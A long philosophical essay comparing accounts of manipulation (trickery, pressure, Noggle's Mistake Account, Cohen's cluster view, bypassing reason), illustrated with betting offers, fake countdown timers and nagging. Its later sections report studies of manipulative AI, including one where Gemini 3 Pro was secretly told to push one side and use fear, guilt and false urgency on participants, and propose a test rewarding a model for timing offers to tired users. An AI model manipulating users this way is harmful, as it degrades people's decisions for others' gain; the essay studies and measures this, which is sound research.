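Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is similar, but adds that people fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. Writers in this group also disagree about whose ideals count. According to *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Noggle's definition refers to the norms that the influencer endorses, so he doesn't need a theory of autonomy or practical rationality. It also implies that a preacher who terrifies people about a hell he sincerely believes in isn't manipulating them, even if he is wrong. Others, such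 as Jason Hanna, think that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty.

### What Othello lacks

These definitions work best for Iago, who convinces Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, largely by insinuation and with the help of a handkerchief. Othello eventually murders her. All the definitions above class this as manipulation, and together they describe well what Othello lacks. He doesn't see how he came by his false belief, he takes an enemy for a friend, and his jealousy has no real basis. The definitions describe gaslighting just as easily, which means getting someone to doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours. The victim lacks a fair estimate of their own reliability.

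We learn from the situational account only that Othello chose terribly and that Iago's plan depended on his doing so. Both points are true, but a friend who wanted to help him would need to know more, such as where the handkerchief came from.

Knowing what the victim lacks also lets researchers test whether that lack explains why the manipulation works. Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia quotes, wrote that manipulation works through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If so, it should stop working once the person knows about the chain. A researcher could tell half of a shop's visitors that its countdown clock restarts every night, then compare sales between the two groups. The researcher would not have to find out which mattress was best for each visitor, whereas the formula for the situational account requires a value for every option.

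The false timer is therefore clearly manipulation on Goodin's account and on the trickery account. The shop has tricked the shopper even if she turns out to love the mattress. On the situational account, the shop hasn't manipulated her if buying really was her best option, which most people would probably find odd.

The fake timer is a slight problem for the hidden-influence account. Shoppers can see the clock, and most know what countdowns are for. They don't know that it is false, but anyone who comes back the next day can find out. If that makes the influence easy to notice, a clumsy fake timer isn't manipulation on this account. A defender could plausibly reply that people in a hurry don't come back to check, but this makes the hurry part of the explanation.

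The 2 a.m. betting offer doesn't count as manipulation under Goodin's test, because it deceives nobody. Whitfield's definition fits it better, since the company can always say that it sends promotions at all hours. On the hidden-influence account, whether the offer is manipulative depends largely on whether the customer knows that the app has noticed the losses. If the message began, "You have lost £200 tonight, and people in your position usually accept," nothing would be hidden any more. If 40% of customers still accepted, the offer would still be manipulative on the situational account, but not on the hidden-influence one. This disclosure would probably put some people off, but it is hard to believe that it would make the offer all right.

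*Manipulative Actions* has a better answer than either, because it counts temptation as manipulation. One of its starting cases is Satan tempting Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by truthfully reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. The paper describes tempting someone as trying to produce "a situation in which one's motives are not ideal". So this version of the trickery account covers an offer with nothing false in it, as long as the bettor thinks he ought to stop, although "trickery" is a strange name for that.

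### People who nag openly

Most critics of these definitions start with cases of open pressure, such as the child nagging for ice cream. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke also make it obvious what they want, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person is after. Noggle adds the "Daisy" television advertisement from the 1964 American election, in which a small child counts flowers until a nuclear explosion interrupts her. People often treat it as a paradigm of manipulation, but he finds it difficult to see anything deceptive about its appeal to fear.

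The objection works even without pressure. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) imagines someone in a photocopier queue who asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". Everyone else in the queue has to make copies too, so the reason is empty, but Cohen cites research in which it worked as well as a real one.

Whitfield replies to such cases that manipulators need only be able to deny their intentions plausibly. This helps with some of them, since a friend who sulks can always claim to be tired. It doesn't help with a child who gets an ice cream by shouting "I want an ice cream" across a supermarket, because the child can't plausibly deny the intention.

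A better defense of the trickery account is that an open tactic can still distort someone's thinking. In another example from *Manipulative Actions*, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, so Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so he needn't be trying to change any of her beliefs. He is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than it deserves when it isn't his turn. Similarly, a guilt trip can make people feel guiltier than they should, and peer pressure can make them care too much about what their friends think.

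This probably covers many real cases. It doesn't cover parents who feel no guilt, overestimate nothing and know that ice cream before dinner is a bad idea, but hand it over anyway. These parents have no faulty belief or emotion, so the trickery account could only explain the case by a faulty desire.

Another option is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. This covers every case but doesn't explain why people use the same word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, but according to the encyclopedia, pure cases of each are easy to imagine. Marcia Baron and Michael Klenk look for the common feature in the manipulator's attitude, while Noggle looks for it in what happens to the target.

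### How giving in could be a mistake

In a 2020 paper, Noggle argued that trickery and pressure both work by getting people to make a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while in pressure it is an *akratic choice*, a choice made against one's own better judgement. Noggle reached this conclusion by elimination. Cohen sets out the argument before arguing against it.

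Suppose, using invented figures, that the parents would value saying no at 10 and giving in at 4, by their own standard, if the child were quiet. The child then starts nagging, and the nagging that would follow a refusal would be unpleasant enough to reduce the value of saying no by 8. Saying no is now worth only 2, so parents who give in have made a sensible decision. If the consequence of refusing were bad enough, as with a threat of violence, this would be coercion. Rewards work the same way, because a big enough reward for giving in is simply a payment, and it is sensible to accept it.

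Now suppose the nagging would reduce the value of saying no by only 3, so that saying no is still worth 7 to the parents and giving in is worth 4. If they know this and the nagging works anyway, they have knowingly taken the worse option. Noggle concludes that pressure which is neither a good enough offer nor coercion can succeed only if the target chooses akratically, against their own better judgment. Trickery and pressure then both succeed because people make mistakes, which is why he calls this the Mistake Account.

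Noggle developed the idea in a 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, which argues that all ordinary manipulation, including flattery, misdirection and emotional blackmail, induces mistakes. "Ordinary" excludes brainwashing and the direct reprogramming of minds, which philosophers discuss in debates about free will.

The argument assumes that people who respond sensibly to a change in their options haven't been manipulated. An example from Barnhill makes this doubtful. One partner wants to go camping and the other doesn't. While they are discussing it, the first asks the children who wants to go on a camping trip, and the children cheer. The reluctant partner correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint the children. Cohen considers this a clear case of manipulative pressure in which nobody makes a mistake.

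Noggle could answer that the partner changed the options, which he regards as different from manipulation. *Manipulative Actions* compares the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. This answer is consistent, and the situational account implies the same conclusion. But the reluctant partner would almost certainly complain of manipulation, and it seems somewhat unreasonable to tell them they are misusing the word.

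The claim about akratic choice also has a gap, because pressure might change people's judgement instead of getting them to act against it. After half an hour, the parents may sincerely believe that one ice cream never hurt anyone. If they believe it only because they are worn out, the belief is faulty, so they have made a mistake and the Mistake Account still applies. But they haven't chosen akratically, so manipulative pressure can't work only through akratic choice. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, admits there that it "remains to be seen" whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

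### Making a mistake and being likelier to make one

The Mistake Account is very close to the situational account. In 2018 Noggle proposed a question, quoted by Cohen, for telling manipulation apart from harmless appeals to emotion: "Is the influencer trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making situation?" A defender of the situational account would ask nearly the same question. The two accounts also agree about the child whose nagging would leave the parents 3 worse off. Parents who give in get 4 when they could have had 7, which is both akratic and a loss by the formula.

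The two accounts differ about people who resist. If the betting app sends its bad offer to 100 users at 2 a.m., with the same acceptance rates as before, 40 accept, including 5 who would have accepted when calm. On the Mistake Account, the firm has manipulated about 35 people. It tried and failed to manipulate the 60 who declined, and the other 5 would have made the same mistake anyway. On the situational account, as the formula states it, the firm has manipulated all 100, because it put them all in a situation where they were more likely to choose badly.

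Noggle's way of counting is closer to ordinary English, since hardly anyone who deleted the message would say that the firm had manipulated them. But no one, including the firm, can tell which 35 of the 40 made a mistake because of the hour. The situational account needs only the two acceptance rates, which the firm probably has. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still broken the law. The situational account may be more useful to a regulator, even if "exposed to manipulation" would be a better description of the 60 who declined.

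A mistake can also lead to a good choice. Suppose Irving keeps Tonya away from her abusive partner by inventing a story about something the partner did last week. She now has a false belief, so on the Mistake Account he has manipulated her. This explains why it would have been better to find another way, which the situational account could not explain.

But suppose Irving nags her instead. Tonya has already decided that she should stay away, so when she gives in, she acts on her better judgement rather than akratically. She also has no faulty belief. If this is still manipulation, the Mistake Account has the same trouble with it as the situational account.

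The 2 a.m. offer shows another difference. If the bettor knows he should stop and accepts anyway, he chooses akratically, and the Mistake Account covers the case. But some people who have lost all evening believe they are due a win. A bettor like this acts on his own judgement, and although his belief is false, the app didn't give it to him and may never have mentioned it. On the situational account this doesn't matter, because the firm picked a time when he was more likely to choose badly and profits from that. Noggle could say that the offer produces a new mistake by directing the bettor's attention to the wrong things. That may often be true, but it would need evidence in each case, and the firm's choice of hour would be equally objectionable even if the offer caused no new mistake.

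### Manipulation without a mistake

Several of Cohen's examples are meant to show that manipulation doesn't require a mistake. In one, somebody is wavering between two options only because they find it hard to make final decisions. Everyone can see that one option is better by the person's own standards, and that option may soon disappear. A friend rushes and prods them until they shout that they will take it. This is like nagging Tonya to stay away. The friend uses pressure, and the target ends up with what they wanted.

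In another example, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D rather than A, and Gabby doesn't mind which. Daphne is afraid to leave it to chance, so she first gives Gabby good arguments for choosing B. Once Gabby is used to B, moving to C seems sensible, and later so does moving to D. Gabby reasons well at every step and never learns that there was a plan. She hasn't made a mistake, and because A and D are equally good for her, she hasn't lost anything. The example therefore counts against the situational account as much as against Noggle's. The hidden-influence account easily explains why this is manipulation, although it has a lot of trouble with nagging.

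Cohen also describes a beggar who follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity but wouldn't have stopped in the street. Now his hand is in his pocket and his children are watching, and he wants to set them an example. He gives, acting on his own values. The beggar's method is much like the betting app's, since both reach people when they are least likely to refuse, but the bettor ends up with something he would have been better off without.

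This example is less convincing than the one about Daphne. Cohen says the father prefers to give to organisations, though he has nothing against giving to individuals when the occasion arises. Noggle could say that embarrassment got the father to act against that preference. And if it didn't, some people will think the beggar simply picked a good time to ask.

Other examples are meant to show that causing a mistake isn't enough for manipulation. In one, a passer-by asks a man whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but he doesn't want a conversation, so he says he has no idea. The passer-by now has a false belief, so the trickery account counts this as manipulation. Cohen thinks it is merely a lie, because a manipulator has to understand something about the target and make use of it, and this man gives the passer-by no thought.

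Todd had a similar intuition about the man who sends drivers to Minsk. The situational account gets that case wrong but does better with the grumpy man. His gain is being left alone, and he would gain just as much if the passer-by ignored him and found the market anyway. Because his gain doesn't depend on anyone choosing badly, he isn't manipulating the passer-by. The gain condition can therefore separate some lies from manipulation where the trickery account can't.

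Cohen's most general objection is about the word "ideals". People who dress up for an interview, or tidy a house before showing it to buyers, create impressions that go beyond the evidence. Noggle himself doubts that this should be called manipulation. Yet the buyers do fall short of an ideal, since fresh flowers are no evidence that the roof is sound. Cohen concludes that the test is whether an influence goes beyond what people normally accept. That depends on the relationship and the occasion, and he doesn't think any definition could spell it out in advance.

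### Doing without a definition

If Cohen is right, philosophers have been looking for something that doesn't exist. Felicia Ackerman similarly wrote in 1995 that no single feature of manipulation is necessary or sufficient. Cohen proposes that manipulation is a *cluster concept*. Something falls under a cluster concept if it meets enough of a list of criteria in the right combination, and the more criteria it meets, the more typical it is. The usual example in philosophy is "game", since chess, football and patience are all games but it is hard to find anything that every game has in common.

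Cohen lists ten criteria for manipulation. Two concern what the influencer intends and how strongly. Four concern what happens to the target: whether the influencer gets into their head, exploits a psychological weakness, bypasses their rational control, or affects them badly. The other four are whether the influence is hidden, whether it serves the influencer, whether the target is a pawn in a larger plan, and whether people would normally expect such influence in that setting.

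The 2 a.m. offer fits this list well. The company exploits a weak moment for its own profit and doesn't say why it is writing now, though people do expect promotions from betting apps. The false timer also fits well. Unlike the grumpy man's lie, it relies on knowing how people behave when something is about to run out. The nagging child exploits a weakness for personal benefit, but hides nothing, has no elaborate plan, and does what parents expect of children. By this list, nagging is a less typical kind of manipulation, which seems about right.

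The list includes exploiting a weakness, harming the target's interests and serving one's own, which together make up much of the situational account. On Cohen's view, the situational account therefore describes one common and fairly nasty kind of manipulation, and is mistaken only when offered as a definition of all manipulation.

The cluster view has a serious weakness. Its ten criteria have no weights, so two people can agree about all of them and still disagree about whether something is manipulation. Cohen answers that we recognise manipulation by perception, much as we recognise a face. According to the encyclopedia's summary, we perceive someone operating a person as if they were a mechanism. This may well be how people use the word, but it doesn't help when a betting company and its critics look at the same message and perceive different things. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*,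 Cohen (2025) also comes close to giving a definition when he says that the "essence" of manipulation is treating others like machines. He can say that the comparison is a metaphor and fits some cases better than others, but then we need to know how well it has to fit.

Sophie Gibert argues that we can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Barnhill has more recently suggested finding the feature that led someone to complain of manipulation, and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. For the timer, we would ask whether a shop may invent a deadline. For the 2 a.m. offer, we would ask whether a company may use a customer's losses to decide when to write to them. These are good questions, and easier to answer than what manipulation is in general. Sunstein similarly thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law.

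Noggle and Cohen have since debated each other in an exchange that the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled for September 2026. *Manipulation: A Debate* (De Marco and Davies, 2026) introduces the exchange. Each author presents his own view and replies to the other's, and four other philosophers are to comment in March 2027. Noggle's main article is about the four main elements of the Mistake Account, according to the journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026).

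In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong is present in every case. Some manipulation involves no deception, some involves no exploitation, and some shows no disrespect for anyone's autonomy. He adds that manipulation isn't inherently bad either, since it works as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other when rational persuasion would fail or backfire.

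This argument is much easier to make if manipulation is a cluster. If Noggle is right, every case of manipulation involves inducing a mistake, and that seems always to count against an act. Cohen would then have to show that inducing a mistake is sometimes perfectly innocent, or find a convincing case of manipulation in which nobody makes one. Daphne's scheme is probably the best candidate, because Gabby reasons well throughout and loses nothing. But if she loses nothing, it is less obvious what she can complain about, apart from not having known about the plan.

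## Manipulation as bypassing or impairing reason

Gabby's case is a problem for perhaps the most common idea about manipulation, that it bypasses a person's reason. Daphne's plan works only because Gabby thinks sensibly at every step. The idea is still attractive. Rational persuasion works by giving people reasons to think about, so it is natural to suppose that manipulation works by stopping them from thinking or making them think badly.

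### Influence that skips thinking

On the strictest version of the bypassing account, manipulators get people to act without any input from their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the popular idea of subliminal advertising. Suppose a cinema flashes "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience goes out and buys Coke without weighing anything up. Hypnosis would work in much the same way if it were as powerful as it is in films.

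In 2007, the philosopher Eric Cave distinguished people's "concerns", which are what they consciously favour, from their unconscious motives. He calls influence that works through the unconscious motives "motive manipulation". *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) adapts one of his examples. Two people are on their way to a play that one of them doesn't want to see. He sets off his companion's compulsive tendency to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play, even though she had decided to go and has learned nothing that counts against going.

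Hardly any everyday manipulation is like this. The encyclopedia points out that none of Irving's ten tactics would qualify, because all of them leave Tonya thinking about what to do. Cave never claimed that all manipulation works through unconscious motives, and the power of subliminal messages is almost certainly a myth. If the strict version were right, there would be little manipulation outside fiction. A defender could require only that the influence escape *conscious* reasoning, but this leads back to the hidden-influence account, which has trouble accounting for nagging.

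### Influence that spoils thinking

The looser versions allow that the target thinks, perhaps for a long time. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This distinguishes a con man from a robber, but it also excludes most of Riker's politicians, who changed the options.

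In earlier work, Sunstein asked whether an influence sufficiently engages people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his recent book, instead describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The two tests differ because someone can engage a person's reflection without respecting it. For example, a seller who buries the one important clause in forty pages of accurate contract gives the buyer plenty to think about but doesn't respect the buyer's capacity to choose reflectively. Sunstein doesn't offer this as a complete definition, and says the book will also give a second, "quite different" account.

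*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein 2025) gives two reasons why manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfare reason is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. The situational account is closer to the welfare reason because it is about how well people end up choosing. Sarah Buss raised a difficulty for the Kantian reason in 2005, arguing that manipulators don't take away their targets' choices and usually depend on them to choose.

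The looser versions cover too much. They count dressing well for a date as manipulation, since clothes aren't reasons. A more serious example is graphic health warnings, which Sunstein lists among the puzzle cases at the start of his book. If a photograph of a diseased lung gets a smoker who already knows all the statistics to stop, it does so through fear or disgust, since he learns nothing new from it. The Golden Rule also often works by getting people to imagine how something would feel, but a parent who asks, "How would you like it if he took your bike?" is hardly manipulating the child.

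The obvious reply is that emotions can be part of reasoning. The smoker may have known the figures for years without connecting them with his own death, and the photograph may help him to do so. But fear can also hinder reasoning. In another of Gorin's examples, officials frighten the public through friendly media so that people will accept a security bill that tightens the officials' hold on power. To distinguish this use of fear from the cigarette packet's, we need to know which fears help people to think. As the encyclopedia notes, that is very close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

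The situational account does give an answer here. If the smoker wants to live longer and the photograph gets him to stop, he has chosen better by his own standard, and it doesn't matter whether he stopped out of fear or because he calculated the risks.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because a manipulator doesn't have to bypass or damage anyone's reason. In his first example, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at his public appearances, although he doubts that God exists. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones's plan depends on their drawing that conclusion, so he hasn't bypassed their reason.

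One could say that Jones subverted the voters' reason by giving them something false to reason from. So Gorin considers what "subverting" might mean. It can't always mean producing a state of mind that interferes with thinking, because some manipulators use a weakness that is already there. In his example, a doctor has privately decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient a scarce treatment she is demanding. He truthfully quotes the fatality rate instead of the survival rate, and she decides it is too risky. He has relied on a bias she shares with most people, without frightening or confusing her. Perhaps, then, subverting someone's reason means preventing it from fulfilling its function, which is to guide them towards what they have good reason to do.

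Gorin replies that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons. Claudia Mills had written that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about what works will also use a good reason whenever it works better.

Suppose a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To gain your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice and making true claims that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. All his arguments were sound, and you chose well when you followed his advice. But if you later read about his plan in his journal, you would probably feel that he had been manipulating you.

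In Gorin's other example, also about an election, candidate Green cares only about global warming but can't win on it. She learns from pollsters which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then aggressively pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. We can even suppose that the popular policies were the right ones.

Green's case is the weaker of the two. Her voters didn't know what she mainly wanted to do in office, and most of them would have liked to know, so it looks a lot like deception by silence. The planned lie is harder to explain away. A defender of the bypassing account could reasonably say that the man was only preparing to manipulate you, just as a burglar who studies a house hasn't yet stolen anything. This would hardly reassure someone who had just read the journal, but the situational account also implies that he hadn't yet manipulated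 you, because nobody chose worse.

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey describes a more ordinary way of manipulating with reasons. The speaker argues honestly for something they believe to be true and justified, but deliberately leaves out a fact that might mislead the listener. For example, a doctor who recommends a vaccine might not mention that another patient fell ill the day after having it, because she knows this was a coincidence. Under the situational formula, she isn't manipulating a patient who chooses better as a result.

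### Making people respond badly to reasons

Several philosophers have tried to keep the link between manipulation and reason without appealing to bypassing. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational influences that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This account doesn't count the health warnings as manipulation, provided that the smoker thinks more clearly after seeing them. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient whose doctor frames the options so that she picks what she would want when well. The framing makes up for the reasoning that her depression prevents, so Hanna's test plausibly implies that it may not be manipulation. Gorin thinks it is manipulation but isn't wrong in any respect.

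Hanna's test doesn't cover the planned lie, since your deliberation never got worse, but Gorin's own 2018 proposal does. He describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, manipulators choose what to say by whether it will work, not by whether it is a good reason. Green would have argued for the opposite policies if the polls had favoured them. But a barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, and few people would say she manipulates a jury by presenting sound arguments. Gorin could answer that everyone in court knows what barristers do, but then whether someone manipulates seems to depend on what people know, as it does on the hidden-influence account.

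Massimo Renzo's 2025 version is the most developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The targets then either fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators need the target's power to reason and decide, so they don't disable it. In Renzo's words, it is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Iago's scheme, for example, depends on Othello inferring from a handkerchief that Desdemona is unfaithful.

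The part of Renzo's account about wrong reasons solves a problem that neither the situational account nor the Mistake Account could solve. If Irving nags Tonya until she stays away from her abusive partner just to stop the nagging, she does the right thing for the wrong reason, so Renzo can say that Irving manipulated her. Renzo answers the objection that Irving acted for Tonya's sake by saying that Irving still imposed an end on her, even though she shared it.

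But Renzo's account and the situational account are both incomplete without a view about which kinds of reasons count. The encyclopedia lists at least eight, including objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons. A bettor who takes a bonus because he is bored and enjoys betting may be responding well to one kind of reason and badly to another.

### What happens during the decision, and what came before it

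Hanna and Renzo come close to the situational account, because people who deliberate badly will often choose badly. But on the bypassing account the wrong lies in the process that leads to the decision, while the influence is at work, whereas on the situational account it lies in the situation the influencer has put the person in, compared with others the influencer could easily have put them in.

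A timeshare company might invite a couple to a free weekend and keep them in presentations until nine at night. A lawyer then explains the contract accurately and answers every question, and the couple sign because they are exhausted. Although the lawyer's explanation is faultless, a defender of the bypassing account can say that the process includes the whole day, during which the company impaired the couple's reasoning by tiring them out. That seems fair, so both accounts can treat this as manipulation.

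The two accounts give different verdicts if the company merely waits until people are tired. Suppose it rings people who have just come off a long flight. It hasn't impaired anyone's reasoning, and what it tells them engages whatever reasoning they have left, so it hasn't manipulated them by bypassing or impairing reason. The situational account still counts the call as manipulation, as long as the company could easily have rung the next day.

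The 2 a.m. betting offer is like the phone call. It clearly doesn't bypass reason in the strict sense, since the customer can read it and think about it. It probably doesn't fit Raz's description either, because the losses and the late hour, not the offer, spoiled the customer's thinking. Sunstein's word "respect" captures the case better. A firm that picks an hour because its customers will be least able to reflect then is hardly respecting their capacity to reflect. The result of Hanna's test depends on the comparison. The customer deliberates no worse than he did a minute before the message arrived, but much worse than he would have at noon. If Hanna uses the noon comparison, he has more or less adopted the situational account's baseline.

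The autoplay feed is the first good example of strict bypassing. The next video starts unless the viewer stops it, so watching it takes no decision, and the European Commission's phrase "autopilot mode" is almost a restatement of the strict account. Renzo's version fits the betting offer fairly well but fits the feed less well, because the feed hardly uses the viewer's deliberation.

To apply the situational account, we have to treat not stopping as a choice. We could then compare watching the same videos with autoplay on and off. Suppose someone wants to stop after half an hour, but watches for forty minutes with autoplay off and two hours with it on. The loss is greater with autoplay on, and the advertising revenue from the extra eighty minutes depends on that increase.

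Skipping a decision can't be the whole problem, though. In another of Sunstein's puzzle cases, a city makes clean electricity the default and lets customers opt out to save money. A household that never thinks about it gets clean power, which bypasses its reasoning about as thoroughly as autoplay does. Under the situational account, the verdict depends on the household. Households that care about pollution benefit from the default. For a household that would rather have the money, the default raises the loss, and the city's cleaner air partly depends on that household not opting out. Under the formula, the default therefore manipulates that household.

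The bypassing account is easier to apply than the situational account when an influence affects people's feelings before they choose anything. Sunstein recounts how Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves. They read every post consciously but had no chance to think about how Facebook had selected the posts. Someone who accepts the bypassing account can object to this without knowing whether anyone chose worse as a result. A defender of the situational account needs to know that, and the experiment measured only what people posted.

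### Looking for manipulation in what an AI system writes

This makes the bypassing account useful for testing AI systems, since researchers can look in a transcript for attempts to bypass reason, whatever the user does next. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for doing so in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they also include Daniel Susser, who co-wrote the hidden-influence account.

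They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. An AI system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer.
2. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

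"Quality" refers to how people decide, not to how close they come to the best option, though the word suggests the situational account.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* is the harm manipulation does to a person's reasoning, regardless of the outcome. *Outcome harm* is the harm that results, and honest persuasion can cause it too, as when good advice about diet leads someone to develop an eating disorder. They focus on process harm, partly because outcomes vary between users. Encouragement to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.

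They then rank persuasive techniques by their risk of process harm. Deception, gaslighting, threats and similar strategies are near the top. Changes to the "choice environment", such as defaults and selective information, come in the middle. Personalisation comes last, because there is nothing wrong with fitting a sound argument to the listener. The timing of a message and the user's mental health appear separately from the ranking, as background conditions that can make people easier to persuade.

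A defender of the situational account would arrange this differently, because a system that has detailed information about its users and can time its messages may not need to gaslight anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues partly accept this point, since they warn that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

### Ten thousand conversations

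Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, applied the framework to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. They assume this always does some process harm, although Cohen denies that manipulation is even *pro tanto* wrong. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

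Each participant first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of invented health supplements. About a third then read a set of one-sided cards. The others chatted with the model, which had secret instructions to push one side. It was also instructed to use manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on their investments.

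To measure the process, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, hostility towards other groups, attempts to make users doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the secret goal.

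They measured outcomes by comparing the conversations with the cards. The table shows the odds of switching to the model's side after the conversations divided by the odds after reading the cards, so 1 means no difference.

| | Told to manipulate | Given only a secret goal |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Finance | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Health | 1.42 | 0.79 |

Odds are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people switched and 175 didn't after talking to a model instructed to manipulate, so the odds were 1.87. After the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The ratio of the two is 3.44. In health, the ratio is 0.79, which is not clearly different from 1.

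In the policy conversations, the share of responses with manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate, but the instruction had no significant effect on what participants believed or did. It did affect some results in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, and hostility to other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues reasonably conclude that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to predict whether people will change their minds.

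The counts are also rough. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human judges only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. And a change of mind isn't evidence of manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy." They suggest that people may have changed their investments because a conversation helped them understand the details better than the cards did.

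### Measuring how well people chose

A test built on the situational account would score the participants' choices instead of the model's sentences. Akbulut and colleagues came close to this in their finance study, where they asked people to invest for the highest possible profit over five years. But the model pushed the safe fund in some conversations and the risky one in others, and the researchers counted a switch in either direction as a success, even though at least some of the people who switched may have been choosing better.

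The information participants received doesn't settle which fund was better. For British and American participants, the safe fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25% or more. If the risky fund gains or loses exactly 25%, and both funds have good years at the same time, the risky fund has the higher average return only when more than 57.5% of years are good.

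Suppose the researchers had told everyone that half of all years are good. £1,000 would then earn an average of £30 a year in the safe fund and nothing in the risky fund. Anyone the model persuaded to move £300 from the safe fund to the risky one would earn £9 a year less on average, and anyone it persuaded to move £300 the other way would earn £9 more. If equal numbers did each, the model would have changed many people's minds without making their choices worse on average.

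The researchers would also have to vary the situation while keeping the arguments the same. Half of the participants might talk to the model when they were fresh, and the other half after two hours of tedious work or a run of losses in a game. A message with none of the eight cues could easily do more damage to the tired group than a frightening one did to the fresh group. A more demanding test would reward the model for every bad deal that someone accepted, let it decide when to make the offer, and see whether it learned to wait until people were tired. If 10 out of 100 fresh participants accepted and 25 out of 100 tired ones did, a model that waited would owe 15 of its 25 acceptances, or 60% of its reward, to tiredness making people choose worse.

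The situational test wouldn't work for questions with no agreed best answer. One policy in the study was replacing India's farm subsidies, and nobody could calculate how much a participant lost by changing sides on it. Researchers could ask people what they wanted from the policy, but that would soon lead to arguments about economics. Counting cues at least detects a model that frightens voters, whichever way they vote. The situational test would also be a waste of money if tired people chose about as well as rested ones.

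## Whether situations change how well people choose

The situational account depends on people choosing measurably worse in some situations than in others, even when their options are the same. There is plenty of evidence that people choose *differently* when they are aroused, hurried or tired, but much less that they choose *worse*, and some researchers who looked for such evidence didn't find it.

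Researchers can't easily show that a choice is worse without relying on their own tastes. One way to do so is to offer people a *dominated option*, which is worse than another option in some respect and better in none, such as the same bet with a smaller prize. Another is to look for inconsistency. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea can't be getting their favourite every time. Researchers can also ask people later whether they regret their choices.

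Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary (the standard deviation). If tired people do worse than rested people by a *d* of 0.2, which is conventionally considered small, a randomly chosen tired person will do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 56% of the time. If *d* is 0.8, which is considered large, this happens about 71% of the time.

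### Craving, hunger and sexual arousal

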